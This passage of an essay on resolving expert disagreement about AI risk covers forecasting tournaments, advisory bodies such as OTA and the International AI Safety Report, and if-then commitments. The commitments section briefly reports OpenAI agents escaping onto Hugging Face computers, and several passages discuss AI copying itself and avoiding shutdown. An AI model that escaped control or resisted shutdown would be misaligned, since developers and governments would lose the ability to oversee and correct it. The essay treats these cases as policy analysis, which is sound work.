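Governments can ignore citizens' recommendations too. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the EU panel's 23 recommendations will "inform" the European Commission's work, which does not oblige the Commission to adopt any of them. President Macron promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter", but he immediately rejected three of them, and parliament weakened others.

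Deliberation had more effect in Ireland. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and 64% of the members who voted favoured allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendations, the government called a referendum, and 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. The assembly had a set procedure for getting its recommendations to people with the power to decide, and it did not have to persuade a company to act against its interests.

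## What deliberation among experts and officials achieves

Most members of a citizens' assembly arrive without a firm opinion on the subject. People who work on AI risk usually have one, and many have defended it in public for years, so changing their minds is a harder test of careful discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, has run this test twice.

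### Months of argument, little movement

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. About half were specialists in AI, pandemics, nuclear war or related risks. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. Participants made forecasts alone, then explained and revised them in teams, and could earn money by persuading others.

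The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, their figures were 12% and 2.13%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

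Some participants blamed the format. They argued in comment threads, usually waiting more than a week for a reply, and about half the specialists dropped out. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, which is that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. Those who argued most strongly that AI is dangerous made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

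In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a better format (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved many of the concerned participants. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

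Every participant forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
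| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Even the small change in the concerned group had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had moved some probability from catastrophe to AI takeover, and may have been as worried as before, because the definition of catastrophe does not cover a world in which AI rules over a large and prosperous population.

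Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the two sides still disagreed. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists largely matched the arguments the other side gave. The concerned participants knew, for example, that sceptics thought it very hard to kill everyone and distrusted long chains of theory. However, Rosenberg and colleagues made this comparison themselves, and a few participants still felt misunderstood, so blind judges would have given a stronger test. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement.

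These results count against the hope that experts will agree on AI risk if they talk long enough. They are weaker evidence about undecided experts, since the institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly. The study also had no comparison group that spent eight weeks reading the news without talking to opponents.

### A map of the dispute

The participants did find out what they disagreed about. In effect, they applied Chalmers's test for verbal disputes by replacing a contested term with countable outcomes, and they still disagreed. When the researchers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the disagreement was not just about whether a few people would survive.

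Both groups expected AI to outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. But they disagreed about when AI would become the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The groups' estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a halving of the population or a severe drop in well-being. The concerned group put the chance of at least one such outcome at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Because the question changed both the period and the harms, the answers don't show how much each change contributed. But they show that many people labelled sceptics do not dismiss the danger, and one of them said that a 1% risk was high.

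The dispute about dates reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps.

The groups also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. They and the researchers came up with about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising. A good crux must be uncertain and important. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will soon be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it does not, she will lower it to 15.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted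 by their probabilities, is 20%, as it must be if her beliefs are consistent.

By the same arithmetic, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a larger chance would already make today's estimate higher than 0.1%.

The table gives the medians for five of the cruxes. Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person.

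| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
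| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Technologies that could cause extinction are on the way | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

No short-term question explained most of the gap. The first question in the table, about evaluators such as METR, was one of the best at explaining it. On average, learning the answer would narrow the difference between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The average is small mainly because sceptics thought a positive finding very unlikely. If evaluators did make one, the sceptics' estimate would rise tenfold.

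Some popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate of the long-term risk if American economic growth sped up by 2030, if a law required AI systems to be tested before release, or if AI risk became a more political issue. A government that wants to narrow this dispute would do better to fund tests of whether AI systems can replicate and resist shutdown.

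Each group also gave great weight to whether people it respected would change their minds. That may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes position has probably seen new evidence. But it also means that the members of each community can end up waiting for one another to change position first, like the crowd in Granovetter's model.

Karger thinks such figures are useful in practice even if both groups are wrong. He told Rodriguez and Harris that officials who discuss AI risk already assume it is big enough to matter but rarely say how big they think it is. A published estimate gives them something to disagree with. However, such estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, and used different examples, the median answer fell from 5% to about one in 15 million.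 Experts are probably less sensitive to wording, but nobody has shown by how much.

### How the forecasts have fared

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three tests of language models, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

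This seems to favour the more worried side, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The participants who predicted the near future best were no more or less worried about existential risk than the rest, so a good record on questions that have been answered is little help in deciding whom to trust about 2100.

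Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Its members rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the nine months to spring 2026 the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them roughly halved without an organised debate, so events may do more than opponents' arguments to change forecasters' minds. However, the scale does not measure how dangerous they expect AI to be.

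Superforecasters now rate some dangers as more likely than experts do, a reversal of the earlier pattern. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of AI causing an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The participants and questions differ from those of 2022, so these figures cannot show whether the earlier disagreement about extinction has narrowed.

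### Institutions that give regular advice

A forecasting study can show where experts disagree, but no official has to read it. Governments have created bodies to bring expert disagreement to decision-makers. Four of them show that what such bodies achieve depends heavily on who asks the question.

| Body | Who asks | Who answers | What happens to disagreement | Use by decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
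| US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995 | Committees of Congress | Its own staff, with outside panels | Reports set out options and arguments without choosing | Informed legislation until Congress closed it |
| Ethics programme of the Human Genome Project, from 1990 | Funders set themes and scholars propose projects | Scholars with grants | Stays in separate publications | Slow and indirect |
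| International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | Governments that support the report | More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio | The text notes weak evidence and conflicting views | Legislators have borrowed its categories |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity | Summaries that do not prescribe policy | Too early to trace |

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment so that it would not have to rely on the executive branch for technical advice. Six senators and six representatives, drawn equally from the two parties, oversaw the office. When a committee asked a question, such as whether lie detectors work, staff studied it for months or years and consulted a panel that included interested parties. In 1983 the office reported that research had not established the validity of lie detectors for screening employees, and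 in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them. The people who wrote the law had received the report, though it was not the law's only cause.

The office was vulnerable because Congress, which it served, could also abolish it. Some members complained that reports came too late for the decisions they were meant to inform, and the office's doubts about President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space had angered the plan's supporters. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, they withdrew the office's funding, about $22 million a year, despite its neutral wording and balanced board.

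The genome project funded ethical, legal and social research from its own budget. James Watson, one of the dissenters at Asilomar, promised this money as the project's first director at the National Institutes of Health. The share began at about 3% and later rose to 5%, so scholars could work on a problem before it caused a scandal. But critics complained that the scholars' findings had no reliable route into policy. Congress did not ban genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers until 2008. By then the concept of genetic information was fairly well developed, and the law covered a family's medical history as well as test results.

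The International AI Safety Report has a clearer route to policymakers because governments asked for it at Bletchley Park. It makes no policy recommendations, which helps countries with different policies support it. The analysis of SB 53 shows that its categories reached California's legislators. The report also deals with concepts directly, describing loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. This description is stricter than the EU code's and would exclude OpenAI's escaped agents, because the company contained them.

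The UN panel is meant to serve all member states, including many that have no AI safety institute. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 over American opposition. The panel can still inform a government that opposes it, but it will have less influence if the United States, which has the largest AI companies, rejects its authority.

Neither AI body requires its experts to attach numbers to their disagreements, so "experts disagree" could mean that their estimates range from 1% to 2% or from 0.1% to 20%. Adding forecasts like those in the two studies would show officials how far apart the experts are.

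### Agreeing in advance what would count

People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if it appears. Holden Karnofsky has promoted "if-then commitments" as a way to do this. For example, a company promises that if tests show a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company will not release the model until certain safeguards are in place.

A promise to pay for safeguards only if a specified condition is met is cheap for a sceptic. If the safeguards cost $100 million, someone who thinks the condition has a 1% chance of being met expects the company to pay $1 million on average, while someone who puts the chance at 25% expects it to pay $25 million. The sceptic can sign without conceding that the danger is likely, and the worried person gets a rule that applies if the danger is real.

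The condition should be something people can observe before the harm occurs. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone suggested a way to find such signs, which they called canaries after the birds that warned miners of bad air. Experts list the milestones that might lead to a major change and draw arrows from each one to those it would make possible. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good canary because reaching it would bring many other developments closer. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted the warnings to give the public time to take part in decisions. The method depends on the experts' picture of how AI develops, so it may give no warning if a system takes a route they didn't expect.

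Officials drafting a commitment on loss of control might first write that a developer who loses control of a model must suspend it until it is safe. This wording doesn't specify which observations would show that control has been lost or that the model is safe, or who would decide. The officials could adopt the International AI Safety Report's definition, under which control is lost only when there is no clear path to regaining it. But the developer's engineers could then say during any incident, perhaps sincerely, that they have such a path, and nobody could prove them wrong until it had failed.

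A second version applies when an AI system has operated for more than an hour on computers that its developer had not authorised it to use, even if the developer did not notice. An outside evaluator with access to the developer's records decides within three days whether this happened. If it did, the developer stops all tests that give the model internet access, informs the government, and resumes them only when the evaluator confirms that the same escape route is closed.

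The words "whether or not the developer noticed" matter because OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face disclosed the July attack to establish that its own agents were probably responsible. A rule that counted time from when the developer ordered its agents to stop could have left out those four days.

The word "authorised" could still leave a loophole in the rule. An agent that books flights uses other companies' computers with permission, so a developer could avoid the condition by authorising almost everything. To prevent this, the officials would need a list of permitted systems, filed before each test. "Avoiding shutdown" is also ambiguous. It might mean only that a program starts a new copy when somebody switches one off, which ordinary software can do, or that it breaks into secured computer centres and runs there. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a sceptic who hears that an AI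 resisted shutdown may imagine a technicality, while a worried person imagines a system defying a government.

A small difference in wording has already determined whether a government action counted toward a forecast. The standing panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models. In a law, the same wording would determine whether anyone had to act.

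The rule is also limited to active loss of control. It does not apply when a hospital has handed so many decisions to an AI system that the hospital cannot function without it, because the system has not escaped and evaluators have nothing to report. Officials could add a separate test, such as whether the hospital can treat patients safely for a day with the system turned off.

Companies may weaken even a precise commitment before it is needed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Three months later it treated a product as highly capable in biology for the first time. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security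 standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders, about a week before it first applied the standard.

Each company could argue that it had learned more about what was practical, and OpenAI said it would announce any adjustment publicly. But the timing shows why a promise is weak if the company that made it can change it. Keeping the promise seems easy while its condition is remote but becomes hard when the condition is near, which is also when competitors are near it. Requiring an outside body to approve changes would help, as would delaying any change by six months.

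### Rehearsals, joint papers and debates

Some decisions about AI will depend on a conversation among a few people in one company. In *Preparing for "The Talk" with AI Projects* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked for OpenAI and resigned, suggested preparing for the conversation in which a team decides whether to deploy a system that might be dangerous. Colleagues likely to take part could practise it and bring an agreed list of safety problems and possible solutions.

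A rehearsal might reveal that an engineer and a manager mean different things by "contained", and they could agree on a meaning before they are under pressure to meet a launch date. Rehearsing could also teach people to recite objections without examining them. No published trial compares teams that rehearsed with teams that did not. Practice in speaking up will not be enough if managers can overrule every warning, as they did before the Challenger launch, so the exercise should include the people who make the final decision.

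Opponents can also do research together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* collects accounts from scholars who had run joint studies with their critics. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% that nobody's had, and 41% that it was complicated. Many in the last group had learned when each theory holds, even though neither side had won. These results are self-reported, and people who abandoned a collaboration in anger may have been less likely to take part.

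In 2025 Kokotajlo and some of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon surpasses people, wrote a joint article with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology" that will spread gradually. They still disagreed about how fast AI would advance, but they agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should be more open about what they are building. A legislator can use these points of agreement without deciding which side is right about the future.

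Public debates reach far more people. Conjecture, an AI safety company, has a standing offer to debate AI risk with critics. It argues that debates filter out weak arguments and force people to be consistent over time. A reader of the offer objected that many claims sound good on stage but fail under careful analysis, and that speakers who must impress an audience have less reason to look for the truth. The company's preference for opponents with more reach or prominence gives this objection some force, because someone with an excellent argument but few followers is less likely to get a reply.

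At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued against Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell that AI research poses an existential threat. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand, and that share fell by only a few percentage points. The organisers declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners because support for the motion had fallen, although most of the audience still agreed with it. Such a vote does not measure whether anyone came to understand the dispute better.
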